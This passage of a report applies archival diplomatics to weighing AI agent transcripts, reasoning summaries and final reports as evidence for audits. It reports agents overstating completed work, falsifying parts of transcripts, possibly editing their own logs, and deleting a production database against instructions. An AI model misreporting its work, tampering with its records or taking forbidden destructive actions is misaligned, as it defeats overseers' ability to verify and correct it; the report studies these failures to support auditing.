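# Judging whether AI agent logs and self-reports are trustworthy evidence for oversight

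## The records an AI agent leaves and who writes each one

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. It may open files, run commands, search the web and edit code, often for hours and with nobody watching. Companies now give agents work that skilled staff used to do. When something goes wrong, or a customer or regulator wants to know what happened, someone has to work it out from the records. In this report, the auditor is whoever does that work, inside or outside the company.

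Most of these records come from interested parties, which makes the auditor's job harder. The agent writes some of them. The operator (the company or person that runs the agent) produces others and normally keeps the whole collection. How far a record can be trusted depends on its reliability (how well it can stand for the facts it states) and its authenticity (whether it is what it purports to be). Judging either requires knowing how the record was made.

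### How an agent run works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, does that for it and usually writes the log too. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents work in much the same way.

The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model generates some reasoning, then writes either a final message or a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of a tool and its arguments (for example, the command-line tool and a command to display the file README.md). The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt under the same identifier as the call, and sends the whole prompt back to the model.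 This loop can repeat hundreds of times for a single request. It stops when the model produces a message with no tool call in it. That message is the final report, the agent's own account of what it did and found. The transcript is the ordered record of the whole run.

In this design, the model's information about the run is the text that the harness sends back, which includes a file's contents only if the agent opened the file. Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, so when a Codex conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces the history with a shorter substitute. Bolin describes an early version in which the model wrote a summary of the conversation so far, and a later one in which OpenAI's servers return an encrypted item instead. Late in a long run, an agent may therefore be working from a condensed record of its own earlier actions, and an auditor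 who receives only the last prompt will not find the original calls in it.

### The inventory

| Record | Who writes it | Where it usually sits | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and other instructions | Model provider, harness developer, operator and user, each a part | Provider's servers, harness code, configuration files | Each writer, for its own part; the agent, if it can write to the configuration files |
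| Raw chain of thought (the reasoning text a model generates before it acts or answers) | The model | Provider's servers, with an encrypted copy in the transcript | Whoever runs the model |
| Summary of the reasoning | A second model, which the provider runs | Transcript, if the operator asked for it | Operator, in its own copy |
| Tool-call log | Harness, with arguments from the model | User's machine or operator's servers | Operator; the agent, if its tools reach the log |
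| Subagent sessions | Harness, a separate record for each subagent | Alongside the main transcript or elsewhere, depending on the harness | As for the tool-call log |
| Changed files | The agent, through its tools | The workspace | Anyone with write access, the agent included |
| Final report | The model | Transcript and the user's screen | The agent chooses the wording; the operator could edit the stored copy |
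| Logs of outside services | The service that received the request | That service's servers | The service |

The user writes only some of the instructions an agent receives. In Codex, the user's request comes last, after a system message that OpenAI's servers control, the tool definitions, a description of the agent's permissions, and any standing instructions from the user's own files. An auditor who reads only the request therefore sees a small part of what the agent was given.

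Access to the chain of thought is even more limited. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text from its Claude models. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but current models return an empty field unless the developer requests the summary. The response also includes the full reasoning, but in an encrypted block that the harness must pass back unchanged. OpenAI likewise withholds the raw reasoning and includes summaries only on request. Most operators can therefore give an auditor only a paraphrase of the reasoning. An operator can keep the original text if it runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines.

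From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI discards an encrypted reasoning item if someone has edited the conversation before it, for instance by rewriting an earlier tool result. The check is meant to stop competitors from training their own models on OpenAI's output, but auditors may also find it useful. It runs only when the harness sends the conversation back, and deleting a whole item does not by itself trigger it.

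The tool-call log is the most important record for establishing what an agent did, but it can be poorly protected. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves everything that passes through a tool to a plaintext file in the user's home directory. Anthropic states that only file permissions protect these transcripts, that the program deletes them after 30 days by default, and that a setting stops it from writing them at all. The operator can therefore edit, delete or never create the record. Whether the agent can do the same depends on the installation. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite a warning from Huawei Cloud that the open-source agent OpenClaw runs directly on the host machine with the user's permissions. An agent with that access could presumably open its own log like any other file, though a sandbox that confined it to the project folder would prevent this. Agents can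 also falsify a record without editing the file afterwards. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from an incident at OpenAI, and that a small fraction of the activity was missing from the data.

An agent can hand parts of its task to other agents, called subagents. In Anthropic's software, a subagent's tool calls and their results stay in its own session, and Anthropic notes that only the final message goes back to the parent. In the blog post *Inside the subagent trace file*, Pearce found that Claude Code stores a small companion file on disk beside each subagent session, with the identifier of the parent's call. Without that identifier, an auditor would have trouble telling which delegation produced which session. Other harnesses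 store the sessions differently, so a request for "the transcript" may well return only the parent's session.

Some tools run on machines that the operator does not own. Codex, for example, can use a web search that OpenAI's servers provide, or tools from third parties. Whenever a request leaves the operator's network, the service that receives it may log it. These logs are the only records in the table that neither the agent nor the operator writes. Their weak point is attribution, because they may show only that a request came with the operator's password. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outgoing web requests so that the receiving service can verify where they came from. If the operator and the model provider are different companies, the provider is also an outside service, and it receives the full text of every prompt. The provider may not keep that text,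 since some OpenAI customers have an agreement under which the company does not store their data.

### Traces and testimony

Historians have long distinguished traces of an event from testimony about it, and the distinction also applies well to AI agents' records. A trace is a mark the event produced, such as the line a web server writes when a request arrives. Testimony is a statement about an event, such as an agent's final report, and it depends on its author being honest and well informed. A trace can be forged or lost, but an event can leave one without anyone being honest or well informed.

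A transcript contains both traces and testimony in a single format. One fragment that Bolin prints has three consecutive entries: a summary of the model's reasoning about adding a diagram to the README file, the call to display that file, and the text that came back. The call and the output are traces that the harness left as it ran. The summary is testimony, and it is second-hand if another model wrote it. Because all three entries have the same layout, a hurried reader will give them equal weight.

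An auditor can't judge a log entry by its type alone. A tool output records what a command printed, but an agent can run a command that prints "all tests passed" without running any tests, in which case the words are the agent's own. A subagent's message appears in the parent agent's log as a tool result, although it is a report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, whose experiment is discussed below, note that Anthropic acknowledges its Opus 5 model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. An entry's classification also depends on what the auditor wants to establish, since a final report is weak evidence of what an agent read but excellent evidence of what it told the user.

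### An example: the review of 40 files

Suppose a software company asks an agent to review the 40 files of a payments service for security faults. The files are on another company's code-hosting service, and the agent fetches them one at a time. It fetches 31, writes its findings to a new file, and tells the user that it reviewed all 40 and found three faults.

The case is invented, but the behaviour is common. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents file reviews of this kind and compared their reports with their tool calls. In 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap.

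Here is what an auditor would find in each record:

- **Instructions:** the request to review 40 files, which fixes what the agent owed.
- **Tool-call log:** a directory listing with all 40 names, 31 fetches with the contents that came back, and one command that wrote the findings.
- **Raw chain of thought:** perhaps a remark that the last nine files look like routine configuration, perhaps nothing about them. The operator cannot read it.
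- **Reasoning summary:** something like "preparing the findings", if the operator switched summaries on.
- **Findings file:** a trace, in that it exists and has a time of creation. Its first line, "Files reviewed: 40", is testimony.
- **Final report:** a complete review, three faults.
- **Hosting service's log:** 31 requests for file contents, with times, under the company's credentials.

The agent in this version uses no subagent. If it had given 18 of the files to a subagent that opened only nine, the parent's log would contain one delegation and one reply, and the missing fetches would be apparent only in the subagent's session. Smyth and colleagues had to collect such sessions separately before they could count anything.

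### What was done, why, and whether anything is missing

An auditor may use these records to find out what the agent did, why it did it, or whether the records leave something out. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

The first evidence of what an agent did is its traces, which include calls, outputs, the state of the files and outside logs. The auditor still has to define what counts as touching a file. Smyth and colleagues count a file as touched once a tool's output has included at least one line found nowhere else in the collection. A file name in a directory listing does not count, so the agent did not touch all 40 files merely by listing their names. The test is deliberately generous, since an agent that saw one such line of a long file passes it. A stricter test that required every line might put the figure well below 31.

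None of this explains the nine missing files. The agent may have judged them harmless, lost track of them when the harness shortened its history, or learned in training that reporting finished work earns a better score than an admission. The tool-call log would look the same in each case. Evidence about the agent's reasons has to come from its instructions, from its chain of thought to the extent that it is available and credible, and from rerunning the task under altered conditions. Smyth and colleagues leave intent out of their definition of overclaiming partly for this reason. Their definition is adequate for many audits, since the report was false regardless of the agent's reasons.

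Whether anything is missing is the hardest question to answer from the transcript alone. The operator's log shows 31 fetches, nine fewer than the agent's report implies. The auditor cannot tell from the log whether the agent never made the other nine or the log lost them. To find out, the auditor needs a second record with a different writer, such as the hosting service. If the service also recorded 31 requests, the agent very probably skipped the files, though it could have read copies already on the machine by a route that neither log covers. If the service recorded 40, the agent's report may have been true, and the operator's log is incomplete.

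## Tests of trustworthiness taken from diplomatics

Historians and lawyers had to decide what a document could prove long before anyone kept electronic logs, and diplomatics is the discipline that grew out of that work. Its practitioners study how a document came into being, what form it has and who has held it since. (The name comes from the Greek *diploma*, something folded, which also gave us "diplomacy".)

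### From monastic charters to electronic records

In the ancient world, a document counted as authentic if it came from a temple, a public office or an archive. The archival scholar Luciana Duranti, in *Diplomatics* (1989), describes how people abused this rule by depositing forgeries in these places so that they would pass as authentic. Anyone who trusts a log only because it came from a company's official logging system is relying on the same rule.

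Diplomatics began with a dispute over monastic charters. In 1675 the Jesuit Daniel van Papenbroeck published principles for testing old parchments and used them to declare a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I a forgery. By Duranti's account this was a mistake, and it cast doubt on all the charters of Dagobert's dynasty, most of which belonged to the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. The Benedictine monk Jean Mabillon replied in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*. He sorted about 200 documents into categories and compared their ink, script, wording, seals and signatures, which gave later readers a standard for judging doubtful charters. In the nineteenth century Julius Ficker noticed that the dates on some documents did not fit the places where they were supposedly issued, and concluded that an act and its documentation could happen at different times.

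Diplomatics was then studied mainly by medievalists, until Duranti argued in a series of articles from 1989 that archivists could use it on modern records. *The Protection of the Integrity of Electronic Records* reports an early project that took the discipline's general premises about records and examined whether they could still hold in an electronic environment. In *Trusting records* (1998), Heather MacNeil surveyed the methods of law, history and diplomatics from antiquity onwards and concluded that the principles for checking records had hardly changed, although the technology had changed fundamentally.

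InterPARES, an international research project on preserving authentic electronic records, took up the work in 1999. The project's Authenticity Task Force analysed case studies of electronic systems then in use, as *Providing Grounds for Trust II* describes. This analysis led to InterPARES's *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002). One group of requirements supports a presumption that records are authentic before they reach an archive, and the other covers copies the archive makes afterwards.

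### Reliability, authenticity and accuracy

Duranti's *Reliability and Authenticity* (1995) gives a certificate of citizenship as its example of a reliable record, which an official can treat as the fact that the holder is a citizen. A record is reliable partly because its form is complete, meaning that it has every element its kind requires. These elements usually include at least a date, which ties the writer to the event, and a signature, which makes someone answerable.

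Reliability also depends on a controlled procedure for creating the record. Duranti compares a memo that a manager signs and sends through the records office with one that the manager e-mails straight to an employee without filing a copy. Both are originals, but the employee could safely act on the first and ought to check the second. The author must also be competent, with both the authority and the capacity to issue the record. Duranti adds that the record should be made soon after the event, by someone who has a duty to get it right or a direct interest in doing so.

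A record is authentic only if it has not been tampered with or corrupted. Duranti's *From Digital Diplomatics to Digital Records Forensics* (2009) divides authenticity into identity and integrity, and lists the information that should accompany a digital record to establish each. For identity, this includes the names of the people involved, the dates of creation and transmission, the action the record belongs to and its links to other records. For integrity, it includes who has handled the record, who is responsible for keeping it, any technical changes and the location of duplicates.

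A record can change and still have integrity. A charter with fading ink, for example, has integrity if its text is legible and complete. Duranti (2022), in *Why a world gone digital needs archival theory more than ever before?*, contrasts this with bitwise integrity, which is lost if a single bit changes. An auditor may encounter both standards in one case, since converting a transcript to a new file format breaks its digital signature even if every word is preserved.

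Accuracy is the truthfulness, exactness, precision or completeness of the data in a record. Earlier diplomatists did not treat it separately, but InterPARES does, because digital data are easily corrupted when they move between systems. A log from a well-run harness might still have the wrong times because one machine's clock was slow.

InterPARES also requires a digital record to have a fixed form and stable content. The prompt a harness holds in memory during a run fails this test because the harness keeps adding to it and may condense it. A saved transcript can pass, but the strict version of the test requires that nobody can overwrite, delete or add to the data. A plaintext log in a user's home directory fails the strict version.

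Protections for authenticity cannot make up for poor reliability. Duranti insisted in her 1995 article that a message made without set form or controlled procedure does not become reliable when someone seals or time-stamps it. The 2022 lecture makes a similar point about blockchains, since someone could upload a record that was already forged. Hash chains and other cryptographic protections for agent logs have the same limit, because they can only preserve what the harness wrote.

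A record can therefore be authentic but false. Duranti's 1989 article gives the example of a certificate that the right authority issued in the right form but with the wrong information. The agent's report above that it had reviewed all 40 files is another example, because the agent wrote it and nobody has altered it, but it is untrue.

A forged document can also contain true statements. Medieval owners whose documents had burned wrote replacements with counterfeit seals and signatures, because without a document they could lose rights that were theirs. Suppose the software company's harness deleted its log after 30 days, and an engineer rebuilt the 31 entries from the hosting service's records. Every entry might be true, but the log would be a forgery if the company presented it as the harness's own.

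Some archivists doubt that anyone can draw this line cleanly. Kastenhofer, in *The logic of archival authenticity* (2015), compares known forgeries with the definitions in ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, and finds the difference between a reliable record and a forgery "not at all obvious". When medieval clergy wrote down an old oral grant and backdated the charter, the content could be accurate apart from the date. Kastenhofer saw professors at the University of Vienna also backdate oral exams to fit the semester dates in the university's computer system. A backdated document is a forgery if it was intended to deceive, but that intention is hard to establish years later. An agent that fills in its progress notes at the end of a run, with an invented time for each step, has also backdated a record, and its intention would be even harder to establish.

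One of Kastenhofer's cases is the *Privilegium Maius*, a set of forged charters that Duke Rudolf IV of Austria commissioned in 1358–59 to raise his own rank. The scholar Petrarch exposed them as forgeries, but a Habsburg emperor confirmed them in 1453, and the invented privileges became law. Similarly, if an AI agent logged an approval that nobody had given, and a manager later confirmed it without checking, the approval would be valid from then on.

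Kastenhofer proposes that archivists label records by how strongly they presume them to be authentic, instead of sorting them into authentic and forged. This would suit agent transcripts well. The agents in the OpenAI incident falsified parts of some transcripts, and an auditor who discarded the rest would lose a great deal of evidence.

### The persons of a document

An auditor has to know who an author was before judging whether the author was competent, and the answer may not be obvious. Duranti's 1990 article in the *Diplomatics* series analyzes letters patent that George III issued for Lower Canada. The king was the author because the document was issued in his name. The writer was Alured Clarke, the lieutenant-governor, who was responsible for the wording. George Pownall, the secretary of the province, countersigned to guarantee that the document had the proper form.

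InterPARES names five such roles for digital records and calls them persons. The table gives a plausible holder of each role for the three agent records that auditors use most.

| Role | Definition | Tool-call log | Chain of thought | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Has the authority to issue the record, or lends its name to it | Operator | Unclear, since nobody issues it | Operator |
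| Writer | Articulates the content | Harness, with the model supplying each call's arguments | The model; a second model for a summary | The model |
| Originator | Has the account or address where the record arose | Operator | Operator's account, on the provider's machines | Operator |
| Creator | Has the record among its own records | Operator | Provider for the raw text, operator for a summary | Operator |
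| Addressee | The party the record is for | The model at its next step; later, an auditor | The model itself | The user |

The mapping fits worst where the table puts software in the role of a person. In diplomatics, a person is an entity with legal rights and duties. Duranti's 1990 article denies that the designers of electronic systems share in authorship, and notes that WordPerfect is not the author of a letter that someone types in it. Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, likewise holds that under existing legal frameworks an AI system is not the author responsible for the actions in its records. That leaves the operator as the author of the log and the final report.

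Unlike WordPerfect, an agent chooses the words, so it is more like the colleague in another of Duranti's examples, who answers someone's letters under general directions and counts as the writer of the replies. Competence is the authority and capacity to do something, and responsibility is the obligation to answer for it. Duranti notes that an absolute monarch had competence without responsibility. An agent with delegated permissions is in much the same position. The auditor therefore needs both the agent's name, to judge how the wording came about, and the operator's, to know who answers for it.

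To judge what a court will admit, forensic experts distinguish computer-stored records, such as e-mails, from computer-generated ones, such as a cash machine's list of transactions. For a computer-stored record, the question is whether the person's statements in it were true, and for a computer-generated record, whether the program worked properly. Both questions apply to a tool-call log, because a harness can accurately record a command that prints a false statement.

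A chain of thought hardly fits these tests. It most resembles a diary, whose author is also its addressee, and a draft, which Duranti's 1995 article describes as provisional and incomplete by definition. Duranti expects diplomatic analysis to reveal little about private writing, because people writing for themselves need not follow rules of form. An auditor should likewise expect to learn little from the form of a chain of thought.

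The final report fits the categories of diplomatics best when it goes to an outside customer, because the operator then answers for a statement to somebody else. An engineer who runs an agent on a laptop is both operator and user, and so is both author and addressee of the report, even though it contains information that is new to the engineer. Often there is also no equivalent of Pownall to sign and confirm that the harness made the record according to procedure.

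### Capacity to misrepresent

Once the auditor knows who wrote a record, they need to judge how easily that writer could have misled its readers. The archival literature already describes several of the relevant conditions. InterPARES defines a trusted custodian as a neutral party with no reason to alter the records or let others alter them. MacNeil, in *Trusting Records in a Postmodern World* (2001), traces archivists' standards back to John Locke, who judged testimony by the number, integrity and skill of the witnesses, whether their account was consistent, and whether anyone contradicted it. For agent records, the auditor can turn these conditions into four questions, about access, ability, incentive and consequences.

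Access matters because nobody can falsify a record they cannot reach, and even limited access can be enough. Kastenhofer describes how Thomas Lowry, an amateur historian, altered a pardon by Abraham Lincoln in the US National Archives. Lowry changed 1864 to 1865 to make the pardon look like one of Lincoln's last acts before the assassination, and archivists did not discover the change until 2011. An agent always has access at the moment of writing, since it chooses the arguments of its calls and the words of its report. Whether it can change earlier entries depends on where the harness keeps them.

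The operator can nearly always access the log and resembles the medieval offices that forged their own documents. Kastenhofer considers such forgeries very hard to expose because their form is correct.

Ability is the capacity to make a falsehood plausible. John Drewe, who sold fake paintings, planted invented sales records in English art archives, using paper and ink of the right period. Martin Allen planted documents in the UK's National Archives to make it appear that the British government had assassinated Heinrich Himmler, but forensic examiners identified them as forgeries from their paper and typeface. A language model, however, can write a false log entry with the right layout and a believable time as easily as a true one.

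An agent can reproduce the correct layout of a record much more easily than it can supply facts it never received. An agent that skipped nine files can claim to have read them, but it probably could not quote a distinctive line from any of them, and it normally cannot add requests to the hosting service's log. Such quotations and log entries are therefore better evidence for an auditor than correct layout.

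The operator's incentive to misreport is the easiest to see, since it may face claims from customers or questions from a regulator. An agent needs no motive to misreport, since training that rewarded reports of finished work would have the same effect. MacNeil remarks that, to a rationalist, the computer would appear to be the ideal observer of record-makers because it has no human self-interest. The harness likewise has no stake of its own, but a company writes it and decides what it logs. An outside service often has little reason to care what the agent told its user, unless the service's own security is in question.

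Consequences are the penalties a writer faces if someone discovers a falsehood. They vary even for people. Lowry escaped prosecution because a five-year time limit had passed, but he received a lifetime ban from the archives. Nobody can fine an agent, and although its developer can retrain or withdraw the model, it is unclear whether that prospect affects what the model writes during a run. The penalties fall on the operator, which usually also holds the records. Legal exposure therefore gives the operator good reason to keep careful logs, but also to destroy them after an incident.

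The answers have to be read together. An operator may badly want the hosting service's log to show 40 requests, but this matters little if the operator can't change that log. The same wish is more worrying when the log is a plaintext file on the operator's own machine.

### The checklist

Together, the tests give an auditor eight things to establish about any record of an agent's work:

1. Persons: who wrote each part of the record, in whose name, from whose account, for whom, and among whose records it sits.
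2. Form: whether it has every element that a record of its kind should have, such as times, identifiers and links to related sessions.
3. Procedure: whether software or a person made it by a fixed rule, close to the time of the event, and whether the writer could have skipped a step.
4. Competence: whether the writer had the authority to make the record and was in a position to know the facts.
5. Accuracy: whether the individual data are exact, and whether they survived any transfer or conversion.
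6. Custody: who has held the record since, who could have changed it, and what would reveal a change.
7. Capacity to misrepresent: the writer's access, ability and incentive, and the consequences of discovery.
8. Corroboration: whether a writer with different interests recorded the same event.

The last item dates back to at least 1995. In an article that year, Duranti listed among the controls on reliability an organisation's practice of making different people record the same fact, or having them report it at the same time to different addressees.

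In its final report, the agent claims that it read all 40 files. The report has a known writer and addressee, and perhaps perfect custody, but the agent may have had an incentive to overstate, and the tool-call log contradicts the claim. The log was produced by a more reliable procedure, because the harness adds an entry for each call as it happens, but its custody is weaker if the operator could edit it. The hosting service's 31 entries then resolve most of the doubt about whether the agent read all 40 files.

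### Offices, routines and accountable people

Diplomatics developed around chanceries, the offices where clerks drew up documents in standard forms and officials took responsibility for them. An agent run has no such office, and archivists had doubts about applying diplomatics to modern records well before agents existed. Duranti's 1989 article concedes that modern bureaucracies have lost much of the old formality and often produce documents that are hard to analyse systematically. Delmas's *Manifesto for a Contemporary Diplomatics* defends a modern diplomatics but grants that medieval archives and current records appear to have nothing in common. Francis Blouin argues that organisations have changed enough to need a new conceptual framework.

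MacNeil raises a deeper objection in the 2001 article, that reliability and authenticity are historical constructs. They come from a tradition in which a good record-maker witnesses an event and writes it down without influencing it, under the close supervision of a bureaucracy. Postmodern critics deny that a record can simply mirror an event.

An agent's transcript partly supports the view that a record is part of the event it documents, because each tool result goes back into the prompt and shapes what the agent does next. The tests from diplomatics are still useful, though. Whatever the history of the idea of evidence, a fetch is better supported if the hosting service also logged it than if it appears only in the agent's summary.

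The objection has less force for routine than for the other two conditions. Software can log every call in the same layout, more uniformly than any chancery clerk, at least until a developer changes the format. The objection is stronger for form. A seal was good evidence partly because it was hard to counterfeit, but a model can easily produce a complete and tidy record. Completeness is therefore weaker evidence in text that an agent wrote than in entries it could not write or alter. The objection is strongest for accountability, because the agent that chose the words cannot be held responsible for them.

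One reply is to put more weight on the system that made the record. In a 2009 article, Duranti proposes combining diplomatics with digital forensics, the use of computer science to investigate digital evidence, into what she calls digital records forensics. Forensic examiners ask whether anyone has tested the process behind a record, what its error rate is and whether someone could tamper with it. They document each step they take with the evidence so that others can repeat it, and they favour open-source software because anyone can inspect how it works.

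This approach works well for the harness, because an auditor can run a known series of calls through it and check that the log matches. It works less well for the model, which may answer the same prompt differently the next time. Repeated trials can show how often a model's reports are false, but not whether a particular report is false.

The other reply is paradata, a term that Duranti's 2025 lecture presents as part of InterPARES's current work on AI. The lecture defines it as information about the procedures and tools used to create and process information, how they operated, and the people who carried out the work. Technical paradata include the model chosen, its version, its test results and its logs. Organisational paradata include policies, staff training and impact assessments. Paradata are meant to cover who used a system, how and with what effect, as well as why it gave a certain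 output. *Responsible Use of AI in Archives* (2025), from the records-management association RIMPA, recommends documenting all this throughout a system's life.

For the review of 40 files, paradata would include the versions of the model and harness, the standing instructions, the agent's permissions, the name of whoever let it run unattended, and the length at which the harness condenses the agent's history. If the paradata also recorded when the harness condensed it, an auditor might learn that the agent wrote its report from a summary that no longer listed the files it had opened, which would give the operator a different fault to fix.

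Paradata can help to identify the people who made the decisions around the agent, but they do not replace the missing official. They are also records themselves, mostly from the operator and the model provider, so the same checklist applies to them. The examples in Duranti's lecture need particular care because they include both logs of a system's inputs and actions, which are traces, and explanations that an AI generates after the fact, which are testimony.

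## Checking the form and completeness of a transcript

An auditor can check a transcript's form first, because this takes only the transcript and a list of what it should contain. If the log format has no field for an element, or the operator never turned on logging for it, its absence reveals little about the run. If most entries have an element and a few lack it, the gaps need an explanation.

### The elements of a complete record

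*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' work, lists the sources needed to reconstruct a run from end to end. They are user instructions, model outputs, retrieval and tool calls, memory operations, observations of the environment, messages between agents, and final responses. An auditor also has to know who was answerable for the run and whether the sequence is whole. A usable record should therefore have these elements:

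1. Agent and model version: to rerun the task on the same software and look up its known faults. A provider can replace the model while the agent keeps its name, so the record needs both.
2. Instructions: to establish what the agent owed and what it was not allowed to do.
3. Delegating person: to identify who set the agent to work and whether they had the authority.
4. Time and order of each step: to tell whether an approval came before the action, and to match entries with logs from elsewhere.
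5. Full arguments and results: to see which 31 files the agent fetched, and not only that it used the file tool 31 times.
6. Errors: to catch a final report that counts a failed call as finished work.
7. Approvals: to find out who agreed to what.
8. Links to subagents: to find the calls that sit in another session.
9. Reason for ending: to distinguish a finished run from one that crashed, hit a limit or stopped on someone's order.

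The elements about authority are the easiest to lose. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted an entire production database, although its instructions forbade such changes. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, notes that investigators can recover the action in a case like this, but perhaps not who authorised it, which policy applied or how the agent reasoned. Solozobov also checked six vendors' trace formats for seven properties of a decision. Completeness ranged from 42.9% to 85.7%, equivalent to three to six of the seven properties, and reasoning was the only gap all six formats shared. The pilot used one annotator and one demonstration example per format, so a working company's logs could be more or less complete.

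### What three formats require

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a log format designed for auditors. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Individuals can submit such drafts, and this one has no formal standing. In the latest version, from August 2026, every entry has 12 mandatory fields:

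- the entry's own ID, its time and its session ID
- the agent's ID and version
- the type of action, its details and its outcome
- a trust level, meaning how strongly anyone has verified the agent's identity
- a phase, meaning whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action
- the previous entry's ID and its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, which helps to expose later changes

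A second Internet-Draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), focuses on delegation. It proposes separate records for conversations with users, actions, delegations and changes in permission. The field names are still placeholders.

The format in common use comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports on its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, and its conventions for generative AI define the names and contents of a span's fields. Datadog (2026), a monitoring company, calls these conventions the canonical vocabulary, but they are unfinished. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The last column of the table below follows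 the conventions as they stood before the move.

| Element | Agent Audit Trail | Kühlewind and Birkholz draft | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Agent version mandatory, model optional | Agent ID only, in the sample records | Both expected if available |
| Instructions | Hash of the configuration, recommended | Conversation records | Off by default |
| Delegating person | No field | "On behalf of" field, optional | No field |
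| Time and order | Mandatory | Time, run ID and preceding event | Start, end and parent of each span |
| Arguments and results | Hashes only | Hashes preferred for results | Off by default |
| Errors | Mandatory outcome, plus error entries | No field in the samples | Error type, if the operation failed |
| Approvals | Optional field for human intervention | Conversation and permission records | No field |
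| Links to subagents | Delegation entry with the subagent's ID | Delegation record | Parent span, if the software passes it on |
| Reason for ending | Closing entry recommended, its cause optional | No field in the samples | Why the model stopped generating, recommended |

Sharif's format has strict rules for order and identity but holds very little content. To protect privacy, it forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. An operator that wants to keep them must store them in a separate system, linked by entry ID. For the review of 40 files, the audit trail alone would show 31 tool calls and 31 fingerprints. An auditor who knew exactly how the software had written out the arguments could identify the files by computing the fingerprint of each of the 40 possible requests and looking for matches. This would not work for a free-form command, because there are too many possibilities to try.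 An auditor who receives a trail in this format should therefore also ask for the separately stored inputs and outputs, and check that the operator keeps them for as long as the trail.

The phase field allows a test that few other logs permit. An entry written before an action should not contain anything the software could learn only afterwards. Sharif's example of a payment agent transferring £500 fails this test. The entry for the sanctions screening is labelled as written before the action, yet it gives the screening's duration as 145 milliseconds. This hardly matters in an illustration, but in a real log it would suggest that the software wrote or changed the entry after the call, and the entry would no longer prove that a check came first.

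Sharif also lists no field for linking one session to another. If an agent splits into parallel paths, each path needs its own session, and the delegation entry in the parent session must refer to the new one. Two developers could therefore follow the draft and put that reference in different places.

### Recording delegation across several agents

Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a user who asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without a record of what each agent asked of the next, the user cannot tell which agent is at fault.

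Even a complete set of ordinary logs may not show which agent acted, or under what authority. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) cites recent work showing that different assignments of authority can produce identical logs. For example, if two subagents share a password for an airline's website, the airline's log will look the same whichever of them books the flight.

Kühlewind and Birkholz address this by giving all the records of a run a shared identifier, which each party passes to the next. A delegation record shows who delegated to whom, with what permissions and until when. In their sample, agent-42 allows a subagent to send e-mail until 10:30. The record doesn't identify the user, so the auditor has to follow a reference to an earlier action record, which has an "on behalf of" field. If the operator lost that action record, the delegation might no longer be traceable to a person.

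The sample records share one run identifier, so they can be read as a single run. Agent-42 uses permission to write to the calendar when it creates an event at 10:00, but the user doesn't approve that permission until 10:02. The agent also gives its subagent permission to send e-mail, though none of the samples shows the agent holding that permission itself. Kühlewind and Birkholz offer the samples only to illustrate the layout, so these discrepancies matter little there. In a real audit, each would be a finding unless the auditor found an earlier grant. The auditor should check every action against the permissions in force at that moment, and every delegation against the permissions the delegator held.

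The draft acknowledges that the design cannot help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operator controls and falsifies every party's records. The design's future is also uncertain. Kühlewind (2026) requested an IETF session on the subject in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. Such a session is the usual first step towards a working group, but the request was marked as declined on 6 July 2026. The draft's latest version came out two months later, but auditors are unlikely to see many records of this kind soon.

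### What OpenTelemetry leaves out

Most auditors will have to work with formats made for developers. TinyFish's essay *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* argues that OpenTelemetry's conventions suit somebody looking for bugs. The conventions identify the software that ran, but have no field for who authorised it, whether a policy permitted a call or whether a person approved the call.

The only field that OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires in every tool span is the type of operation. The error type is also required if the call failed. The tool's name is only a recommended field, although Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.41 made it a compulsory part of the span's title. Arguments and results are not recorded unless someone opts in, because they can be large and sensitive. With the default settings, a log of the file review could show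 31 tool executions and no file names. The auditor should therefore ask early whether the operator had turned on content capture, and since when.

Even with capture on, the recorded text may differ from what the model received. The conventions let operators install code that changes messages before the software records them, for instance to remove personal data. They also let operators move content to outside storage, but had no agreed way of recording where it went. If an auditor finds neither the text nor a reference to it, the text may still exist there.

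A search can also return nothing because a field was renamed. Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's conventions renamed the field for the model's provider, according to Greptime. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specified that existing software should keep using the old names by default. An auditor who searches only for the new name will miss every entry recorded under the old one.

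### How records come to be incomplete

Gaps in transcripts are common (those from the OpenAI incident had some), and most have ordinary explanations. The table lists the usual causes, the signs of each, and the best place to look for the missing material.

| Cause | What shows on inspection | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Compacted context | The prompt suddenly shrinks, with a summary or encrypted item in place of earlier messages | The harness's full log |
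| Truncated output | Text breaks off, or the recorded size is larger than the stored text | The original file or service |
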